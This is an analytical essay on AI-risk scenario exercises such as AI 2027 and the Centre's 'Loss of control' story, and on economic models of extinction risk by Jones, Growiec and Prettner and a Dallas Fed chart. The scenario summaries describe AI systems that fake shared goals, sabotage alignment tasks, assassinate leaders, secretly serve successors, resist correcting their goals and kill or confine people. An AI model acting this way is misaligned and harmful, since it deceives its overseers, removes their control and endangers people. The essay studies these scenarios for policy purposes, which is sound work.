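| Arms race: Hot war | China invades Taiwan, and automated forces fight too fast for human decisions | Governments, with little control over the fighting |
| Arms race: Multipolar world | A nuclear standoff ends in a truce that nobody can fully verify | Three rival blocs |
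| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | AI runs a booming economy and consults people | AI systems, mostly friendly ones |
| Take-off: Loss of control | AI systems kill leaders, seize power and build a successor | One AI system |

People or their governments are still in charge in eight of the ten scenarios, although "Hot war" doesn't show whether they survive. It ends with the US warning that it will treat another attack on its data centres as a nuclear first strike.

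The influence condition fails in both endings of Take-off, including the happy one, "The cognitive revolution". In that ending, growth reaches double digits and most countries have a basic income, but AI systems "no longer act solely in human interest". Some take resources that people wanted and use them to work on mathematics problems. The story ends with humanity pausing to decide what future it wants, but by then people can carry out their decision only if the AI systems agree.

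### Losing control without dying out

In "Loss of control", most of the world's advanced AI systems have been pretending to share human goals. In 2032 they use bird-sized drones to assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in one day, and then blackmail or replace others. The systems also disagree with each other, so they design a joint successor, Descendent, to pursue a weighted compromise between their aims.

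Because a few of the older systems still care about people, Descendent sets aside safe zones with a combined area the size of North America. People there have perfect health and every comfort but are not allowed to leave. Birth rates collapse, and by 2196 220 million people remain, about 97% fewer than today.

In the terms of the earlier identity, this future meets the survival condition but not the influence condition. It may also involve an enormous number of deaths. The authors attribute the shrinking population to low birth rates, but they don't say how many people reached the safe zones or what happened to those who didn't.

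### AI 2027 and the committee's vote

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a single story that splits in two near the end. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to build better ones. By October 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, does research far better than the staff and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to them.

OpenBrain's researchers find strong hints of this but no proof. When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but such probes also give false alarms. After a whistleblower tells the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only two months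 behind.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most of the US government's senior officials, and by the end of 2027 humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor will replace them. The successor secretly serves the AI systems' goals. In mid-2030 it finds that people are in the way of its factories, infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors.

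Output soars between the loss of control and the killing. Politicians are generous to people who lose their jobs, and by 2029 almost everyone can live on a luxurious basic income. Most of the economic policies in the previous section aim for something like this. An economist who had predicted rising incomes and shared gains for 2029 would have been right about both, even though people had lost control two years earlier.

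The "slowdown" ending begins with the same committee. According to the summary of AI 2027, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. This helps it build a superintelligence loyal to the committee. The committee could use it to rule the world but mostly uses its power well. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, and the US gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

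Everyone survives in this ending, but the influence condition clearly holds only for the committee. Other people keep a say as long as the committee's members let them.

The takeovers in the two exercises are very similar. In both, rival AI systems with different goals agree to build a joint successor. One successor sets aside land for people because some of the systems it replaced cared about them, and the other keeps only brain scans and copies of human genomes. Whether billions of people survive therefore depends on how much a few imaginary AI systems care about them, and neither team has much evidence about how much such systems would care. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this part of their work to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

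### A best guess and a hopeful alternative

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then went back to the vote and wrote a second ending, using the events they thought most likely to keep people in control. They describe this in a note on the two endings, but don't give a probability for either.

The race ending is therefore a best guess about what will happen, while the slowdown ending is a best guess about how things could go well. Because the authors wrote the slowdown ending to turn out well, comparing the two endings doesn't show how much the vote affects humanity's chance of survival. Suppose people would keep control 40% of the time after a vote to slow down and 20% of the time after a vote to race. The authors could still have written the same two stories, even though voting to slow down would raise the chance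 of keeping control by only 20 percentage points.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a later scenario on the project's blog, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. It also drops an important assumption of the original slowdown ending, that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down once it knows the system is misaligned.

Most of the authors' other published revisions concern dates. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that they had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts closer again. Kokotajlo's median date for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software went from late 2029 to mid-2028.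 In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly closer still and said they felt somewhat more confident.

The biggest change came in November 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is close to the original story's schedule and makes the committee's decision more urgent. But it forecasts only what AI will be able to do, and people could still control such a system or lose control of a weaker one.

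### What a government would do after reading each

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. They prefer the vote to slow down but reject many of the decisions OpenBrain makes in both endings. In their list of lessons, they warn about racing, stolen models, secrecy, and a small group using obedient AI to seize power. A government that took the story seriously would want to find out early what AI companies have built and to have the power to stop them.

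The AI Futures Project has since made proposals of its own. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "the least bad plan we currently know of", and in August it published *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains tentative proposals for US regulation.

The Centre's scenarios led to a much broader programme. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, in *AI Preparedness*, started with more than forty policies for Europe. Seven staff members rated each one for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and usefulness across the five scenarios, and the report keeps twenty. It rates six as very urgent:

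1. Unify Europe's capital markets.
2. Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay.
3. Create zones where companies can build data centres quickly.
4. Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers.
5. Fund research that makes AI models harder to misuse.
6. Fund basic research on AI safety.

This list is sensible given how uncertain Europe's future is, but the test favours policies that help a little in every future over those that help enormously in one. It could therefore exclude safeguards against a disaster that happens in only one future. Janků and colleagues acknowledge that the list may omit important measures that are useful in only one scenario or face severe political obstacles.

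The report's summary of the five scenarios also leaves out the stories' worst endings. In the summary, Arms Race leads to near-misses and an uneasy balance, but no hot war. Take-off brings great prosperity and makes human oversight "challenging", but no AI system seizes power. The report mentions loss of control later, as a reason to fund safety research.

If the Centre had given the takeover ending more weight, safety research would stay near the top of the list, but the case for new data centres would be less clear. The report rates them as critical in Take-off because Europe will need its own computing power, but in the takeover ending AI systems control such infrastructure. A cautious planner would at least want a reliable way to switch the data centres off. Technology for checking whether countries comply with an AI treaty, which the report places in the second tier of urgency, would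 probably move up. A binding limit on the most powerful models, which is one of the nine questions behind the scenarios but not one of the twenty policies, might be added to the list.

Some advice wouldn't change, such as Janků and colleagues' recommendation that governments protect their tax revenue before AI replaces many workers. They recommend this partly because people who lose economic bargaining power may also lose political power. Protecting revenue is worth doing if people keep control and does little harm otherwise.

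*AI 2027* would also give different advice if its branches ended differently. If Agent-5 had stayed loyal in the race ending, the six people who voted to continue would look wise. The US would have won the race, most diseases would have cures, and the main worry would be the power of whoever gave Agent-5 its orders. If the committee had abused its power in the slowdown ending, readers would ask who should sit on it as well as how it should vote.

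*AI National Security Scenarios* addresses a different part of government, security officials. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, co-hosted the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The report explores several possible futures for AI and what they would mean for national and global security, and it urges governments to act immediately. Security officials are a good audience for such work because they routinely plan for attacks that could destroy or overthrow the state, whereas a finance ministry can usually assume that the state will survive.

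### Whether to include an ending in which everyone dies

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their detailed story by arguing that vague claims are hard to check. If they had written only that a superintelligence would find some way to win, nobody could say which step was wrong. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who recommends *AI 2027*, thinks such stories can help people notice important questions. For example, once readers know what might follow from the committee's vote, they have a reason to ask why people who would lose power by slowing down get to decide.

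Leaving death out can also make a loss of control look too attractive. Someone who is ill or poor might reasonably prefer the Centre's safe zones to their present life. If a scenario's writers think AI might kill these people instead, an ending with perfect health and every comfort understates the risk a government would be taking.

In a scenario this detailed, one doubtful step can discredit the rest. In *My response to AI 2027* (vitalik.eth, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defences would improve along with weapons. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors. He also imagines an automatic system that identifies a new germ and tells people how to adjust their immune systems to fight it.

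This is a good objection to how easily the bioweapon kills everyone. But it requires the second-strongest AI to be on our side, and in *AI 2027* that system has already made a deal with the strongest one. Better air filters also wouldn't give people back control of their governments. If Buterin is right about the weapon, the race ending might look more like the Centre's takeover, with people alive but powerless.

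Adding detail to a story also makes it easier to believe, even though it makes the story less likely to come true. The November 2025 note in AI 2027 was added to prevent misunderstandings about the date, and readers can misunderstand the deaths in 2030 in the same way. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then.

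Critics could add that focusing on extinction draws attention away from much more likely harms, such as mass hacking, lost jobs or a few companies dictating terms to governments. This worry is reasonable, but fear of extinction might instead lead readers to take AI more seriously in general. Several remedies also address both kinds of harm. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for criminals to attack a hospital and for a rival state to steal a dangerous model.

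A less likely harm can be more important than a likelier one. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of the world's people amounts to more than 8 million expected deaths. Scenario authors could address much of the problem by stating how likely they think each ending is, which neither team did when it introduced its endings.

Some decisions don't depend on the extinction ending. If Agent-4 is likely to seize power, the committee should stop using it, whether it would then kill people or keep them in comfortable zones. Whether people would survive matters when a government has to decide how much money, growth or military advantage to give up to reduce the risk of a takeover.

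## The Dallas Fed's chart with an extinction line

In June 2025, Wynne and Derr, two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, included human extinction in a chart of American living standards. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* plots US GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and continues it to 2050 with four lines, one of them for extinction. Like the endings of *AI 2027*, that line has no probability assigned to it.

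### Four lines to 2050

GDP per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression and the arrival of electricity and computers. The first line continues this trend, which would make Americans 63% richer in 2050 than in 2024.

On the second line, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, and Americans end up 68% richer. Wynne and Derr consider this scenario more reasonable than the extreme ones, and call the difference of a few thousand dollars per person "not trivial but not earth shattering either". Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* puts it at about $2,900 a year by 2050. The 0.3 figure is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. The chart omits both the median, which would make Americans 89% richer, and the top of the range, which would more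 than double their income.

The other two lines show a technological singularity, in which AI surpasses human intelligence and the economy changes quickly and unpredictably. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the other, the machines "become malevolent" and humanity eventually dies out. Growiec and Prettner explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that an AI system could cause extinction without malevolence if it had enough power and its goals conflicted with ours, for example over who gets the energy.

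Wynne and Derr call both extreme lines hypothetical, and neither comes from a model. They saw "little empirical evidence that would prompt us to put much weight on either". In November 2025 they revised the article to add three linked references to earlier work. The rest of the article covers how many firms use AI, whom it helps most and whether it could make new ideas easier to find.

Their judgement about the evidence dates from 2025. More than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate is evidence for one step towards a singularity, but not about how a singularity would end.

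### Dividing by nobody

GDP per person is total output divided by the number of people. When nobody is left, that means dividing by zero, so GDP per person is undefined and the line should stop. Moneywise describes the line as collapsing to zero, but a GDP per person of zero would mean that people are alive and produce nothing.

The line could even rise before extinction. Suppose 340 million Americans produce $34 trillion a year, or $100,000 each, and then start dying while their machines stay intact. The middle column below assumes full automation, so output never falls. The right-hand column holds capital and technology fixed and uses the Tool World formula from Sytsma's first RAND report, in which production needs both capital and workers.

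| People alive | GDP per person, full automation | GDP per person, Tool World |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 34 million | $1 million | $224,000 |
| 340,000 | $100 million | $1.1 million |
| 1 | $34 trillion | $97 million |
| 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

The lower rows of the right-hand column are implausible, since one person couldn't run a country's power stations. But GDP per person would still rise as people died, as long as the survivors could use the machines left behind. It would fall only if the disaster destroyed output faster than it killed people, as a war that wrecked the electricity grid might.

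GDP per person is an average over the living, so it doesn't count deaths as a loss. It doesn't measure freedom either. In the Centre for Future Generations' takeover story, 220 million people live in comfort in zones they are not allowed to leave, and their GDP per person could be enormous. Wynne and Derr drew no line for people who survive without influence, but on the Dallas Fed's chart such a line might look just like the one for the benign singularity.

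Population does fall to zero at extinction, so a second panel showing the number of people alive would have solved most of the problem.

### Whether the machines' output would be GDP

In Restrepo's model, total output keeps growing even with no people left. Whether a statistician should call this output GDP is less clear.

Under the United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the 2025 standard for national accounts, production needs an "institutional unit", such as a household, a company or a government. The unit must take responsibility for the process and must own the goods or be entitled to payment for the services. A natural process without human involvement doesn't count, so fish that breed unmanaged in international waters don't add to GDP, while farmed fish do. INSEE, France's statistics office, uses the same definition in *Production (national accounts)*.

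Robot factories that outlast humanity don't fit either category well. People or their machines designed them, so they aren't a natural process, and a company run by AI might still claim to own what it makes. But no human court would exist to recognise the company. On a strict reading of the accounting rule, which statisticians wrote with fish in mind, GDP would drop to zero when the last person died, even if the factories doubled their output the next day. GDP per person would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

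### A line without a probability

Drawing extinction on the chart lets readers see that the other three lines assume people survive. Readers need a probability to do anything more with the extinction line, and putting little weight on extinction could mean 5% or one in a million.

Even small weights can change a decision. Suppose income per person in 2050 is $100,000 on the trend line and $103,000 with the AI boost. For the benign singularity, suppose it is $500,000, the level that a Chinese business site mentions in Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026). Nobody can average these incomes with a number that doesn't exist, so the comparison needs a measure of welfare that also covers death. One simple choice is

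welfare = ln(income / $1,000)

with death set at 0. The logarithm means that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. The formula also treats a life on $1,000 a year as only just worth living.

| Future in 2050 | Income per person | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | $100,000 | 4.605 |
| AI boost | $103,000 | 4.635 |
| Benign singularity | $500,000 | 6.215 |
| Extinction | None | 0 |

If AI is certain to deliver the boost, it raises welfare by 0.030. If it also causes extinction with probability d, expected welfare is (1 − d) × 4.635, which falls below welfare on the trend line when d exceeds about 0.64%. A planner who takes "little weight" to mean a 0.1% chance of extinction should therefore accept this AI, while one who takes it to mean 1% should refuse it.

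Published estimates lie on both sides of that threshold. Growiec and Prettner list 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, and a risk of that size would offset about 60% of the gain. They also report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus give a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 points of it from AI. The harm from a 3% risk would be nearly five times the benefit of the boost, although some of that risk falls after 2050. Metaculus users may also be too optimistic, because they can't lose points for wrongly predicting survival if everyone is dead.

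The comparison is unfair to AI because it leaves out the benign singularity. AI that adds only 0.3 points to growth is probably too weak to kill everyone, so a planner who gives extinction some weight should give the benign singularity some too. With this measure of welfare, each percentage point of probability on extinction cancels out about three on the benign singularity. For a planner who cares only about average income and counts the dead as having none, one point on the benign singularity makes up for almost four on extinction. The choice of measure also matters a great deal in the welfare models that do attach a probability to extinction, including those of Charles Jones.

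### How the chart spread

The chart became popular in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it, according to Moneywise. John Thornhill used it in a column for the Financial Times, and Huxiu traces the version that went viral to that newspaper. Huxiu's article compares the chart to the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and jokes that we will become gods, turn to ash or earn an extra 0.2% a year. (Wynne and Derr's text gives the boost as 0.3 points.)

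Coverage of the chart left out some of Wynne and Derr's caution. The Huxiu article presents the extinction line as a hint that economists must now include such risks in their assessments of the economy, although Wynne and Derr had given a reason for not giving it much weight. In July, Rogelberg (2026), in *AI’s productivity gains are years away*, described the chart as "data" from the Dallas Fed "showing three outcomes for the future of AI", one of them extinction. The lines after 2024 aren't data, and her article doesn't mention that Wynne and Derr doubted two of them.

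The extinction line also had little effect on what people concluded from the chart. Rogelberg reports that Reid is concerned about government debt. Reid hopes that AI will make countries productive enough to outgrow what they owe, but fears that higher interest rates will make the debt unsustainable first. According to Moneywise, he thought the chart was missing a future in which AI turns out to be "a damp squib" and the investment bubble bursts or deflates. Moneywise advises readers not to count on an AI windfall in their financial plans. These concerns and this advice would be the same if Wynne and Derr had drawn only the trend and the boost.

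In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey calls the chart's extreme lines "stories with axes" and complains that they aren't based on a model, a regression or even a spreadsheet. He expects hype from Silicon Valley, but thinks a central bank should rein in myths instead of spreading them.

Richey is right that the lines aren't based on a model, and right to worry about credibility, since a guess plotted on the same axes as 150 years of statistics looks more solid than it is. A disclaimer that the views are the authors' own doesn't help much when headlines attribute them to the Fed.

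But he also treats the trend line as the serious one because 150 years of data support it. Those data are good evidence about how fast the economy grows while people are alive, but very poor evidence about whether people will die out, because no economist could ever have a GDP series that includes human extinction. If the extreme lines were removed, the trend line would still assume that people survive, and readers would have one less reason to notice. Wynne and Derr could have met most of Richey's objection by moving the two stories to a separate diagram and saying roughly how likely they thought each was.

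### A second chart, by critics of growth

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026), published in February, includes a similar chart for the whole world. The chart has five lines, and a supplement explains how each was built. The fastest line is based on an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the next fastest on a paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. The two slow lines come from Goldman Sachs and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the extinction line comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

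| Line | Growth in world GDP per person |
|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 15% in 2027, then 30% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Rises from 2.07% to 18% a year by 2045 |
| Widespread adoption | 2.74% a year for ten years, then 2.07% |
| Modest growth | 2.19% a year |
| Human extinction | Same as baseline AGI until 2030, then a 99.9% fall in 2031 |

O'Neill and colleagues' extinction line still doesn't come from a model. They took its shape from a remark by Yudkowsky, who expected growth of 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Growth on the baseline AGI line reaches 5–6% in 2030, so their path matches his remark fairly well up to that point. Like the Dallas line, the drop doesn't literally show extinction, because a 99.9% fall in GDP per person leaves people alive on a thousandth of their former income.

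In the Dallas Fed's chart, the extinction line and the baseline AGI line are identical until the year everyone dies, so a finance ministry that watched only GDP would see a boom and get no warning of extinction. Output also soars in *AI 2027* before the killing starts.

O'Neill and colleagues also use extinction in an argument for changing policy. They belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for rich countries. They argue that advanced AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth, because companies race each other for profit and because an AI system that learned to pursue growth might treat people as resources. They want non-profit AI labs, limits on AI's use of energy or computing power, and AI that works as a tool instead of acting on its own. They also want AI to aim for "enough" of several things, such as health, education and a stable climate,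 rather than maximise any one of them.

This argument is stronger on racing than on growth as a goal. A company with a competitor close behind has less time for safety tests. But AI companies don't train their models to raise GDP, and Growiec and Prettner argue that any open-ended goal would give a very capable AI system a reason to gather resources, so a post-growth economy could still build dangerous AI.

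O'Neill and colleagues cite the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. They don't give a probability for their own extinction line or estimate how much their policies would reduce the risk, so readers can't tell whether the policies are worth the lost growth. If the policies cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, the reduction would be worth 0.046 on the welfare measure used above, about one and a half times the gain from the Dallas Fed's AI boost.

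## Jones's models of growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024, the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should keep using an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, a planner switches the AI off at once if it carries a 2% risk of extinction a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the planner accepts a total risk of between 2% and 33%, depending on how much people value extra money once they are rich.

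### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simple model, using the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity survives those years with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the extinction hazard from the AI. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. A planner picks the T that maximises

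e^(−δT) · u(c)

where c is consumption per person after T years of AI and u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year of it. Being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the gains and the losses equally, so they don't affect the choice.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar. The planner stops when the two are equal:

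u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones derives today's figure from the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they pay $10 million and expect to save one life. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones takes as average consumption.

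In this model, it is worth starting to use the AI only if its yearly risk of causing extinction is less than a sixth of the annual growth it brings. For an AI that delivers 10% growth, that risk must be below 1.67% a year.

How long the planner continues depends on how quickly the value of life rises as people get richer. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If u(c) = 6 + ln(c), with today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c) too. If growth is 10% and the hazard is 1%, g/δ is 10, so the planner stops when 6 + ln(c) reaches 10, or ln(c) = 4. That takes 40 years and makes people 55 times as rich. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

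American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, so this gain would be enormous, but it comes with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Jones says his hazards are "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth as a generous assumption about AI. The table's rows for hazards of 1% and 2% are his results, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Yearly hazard | Years of AI | Income multiple | Total risk of extinction |
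|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

A safer AI leads this planner to accept more total risk, because the planner uses it for much longer. The planner stops at a one-in-three chance of extinction because another year of use is no longer worthwhile. The same planner would accept up to a 40% chance of extinction if offered the 55-fold income as a single gamble.

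### How risk aversion shrinks the gamble

The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. Log utility is the case γ = 1. If γ is 2, Jones's utility function becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57%.

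| γ | Income multiple | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

These figures are for a hazard of 1%. At 2%, the planner refuses the AI for all three values of γ.

Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic, citing estimates of how individuals behave. But those estimates come from people whose incomes vary by ordinary amounts, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold increase. Jones prefers values above 1 partly because a planner with log utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction if AI brought infinite consumption, which he calls "unappealing".

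Even people with the same utility function would disagree about whether to use the AI, because poorer people have more to gain from growth. With log utility and a 2% hazard, an American with average consumption should refuse it, but anyone who consumes less than 37% as much, or about $15,000 a year, should want to use it for a while. If poorer people prevailed and the AI caused extinction, the people who opposed using it would also die.

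### How longer lives enlarge it

An AI that speeds up science might also cure diseases, so Jones builds a second model in which people die at different rates with and without AI. The extinction risk is now a single gamble at the moment society adopts the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With γ = 2, total well-being is

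W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the death rate plus another 1 percentage point for discounting, net of births. Without AI, r and g are both 0.02 and W is 325. If AI raises growth to 10%, W is 341.7, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, r falls to 0.015, W jumps to 458 and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| Highest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
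|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly matters once γ is 2 or more, while halving the death rate matters a great deal. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units" because both change how many years people live, and that an extra year doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does.

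Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. In the case with infinite consumption and γ = 2, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. If AI doesn't affect the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would now destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

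That 91% depends on the birth rate staying the same while fewer people die, so that the population grows faster forever and the planner counts the well-being of all the extra people. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births is fixed and lives last 200 years instead of 100. In that case, a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would still accept a risk of up to 50%.

The comparison also assumes that only the risky AI could provide the cures. Suppose a slower, safer programme could halve the death rate ten years later. An extra 0.5% of the population would die in each year of the delay, or about 5% in total. If waiting removed an extinction risk of more than 5%, it would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay.

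### How much to spend on making AI safer

In his next paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. He starts with COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit it, and Jones admits that nobody knows whether this was the right amount. His earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow suggested that society would have paid 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

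The value of a statistical life gives a similar result for AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time by spending 5 to 10% of their income each year, provided the money removed the whole risk.

Jones then allows for the possibility that it wouldn't. In his baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Half of it is impossible to remove, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. If society spends a share s of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is therefore

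0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

The planner counts only people alive today and has γ = 2.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Life worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
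| Planner also counts a future population as large as today's | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33%, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

These results don't fit the value Jones himself puts on a life. In the model, the average American has $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about $88,000. That spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

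The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix up years and decades. The model treats ten years as one period, so income is ten years' income. But the formula uses 180 for the value of life, which is the number of years of consumption a life is worth. It should use 18, the number of decades. The gain from safety is therefore ten times too large relative to its cost.

With consistent units, the planner in the baseline case spends nothing unless the risk is above about 2.4%. The 15.8% figure is correct for a risk of 10%. If the planner also counts the future population that Jones assumes, a 1% risk justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year. Jones still says in the abstract of the published chapter (2025) that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered, even without counting future generations.

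The basic argument for spending much more on safety still holds after this correction. The problem is the assumption about how much safety the money buys. A year of American GDP is tens of trillions of dollars, and the first few billion would probably buy far more safety per dollar than the last. For 340 million Americans, a programme that costs $100 billion is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by just 0.003 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. $100 billion is 2,000 times that figure, though spending has grown since then.

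In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if a government puts no special weight on the distant future.

### Growiec and Prettner's more cautious planner

Jones's second model has one moment of danger. Growiec and Prettner, in the April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*, add disasters that come later. They break the probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, into four steps:

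p(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · [p₃ + (1 − p₃) · p₄]

AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the world's important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't conflict at first, then with probability p₄ the AI still can't correct them when circumstances change or people learn something new. For example, its factories might release a pollutant that turns out to be deadly, and it might resist any change to its plans.

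If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. It is also about 19% if such AI is certain to arrive, p₂ and p₃ are both 30% and p₄ is 50%. But the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6% in the first case and 10.5% in the second, so p(doom) alone isn't enough to decide whether the gamble is worth taking.

The best outcome in their model is a takeover that goes well, which they call "cornucopia". They argue that it requires AI to be in charge because slow human decisions would hold back growth. People survive and consume more and more, but the influence condition fails. The planner gives this no weight, since the welfare function counts only consumption and survival.

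Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year with people in charge to one that grows by 30% with AI in charge. With γ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner refuses the AI in most cases:

| Form of the danger | The planner accepts the AI only if |
|---|---|
| Extinction at the moment of takeover | The probability is below 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | It is at least 196 years away |
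| An immediate risk of 0.003%, and extinction after 50 years if the AI can't correct its goals | The probability that it can't is below 1.2% |
| A hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

(One passage of the paper misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

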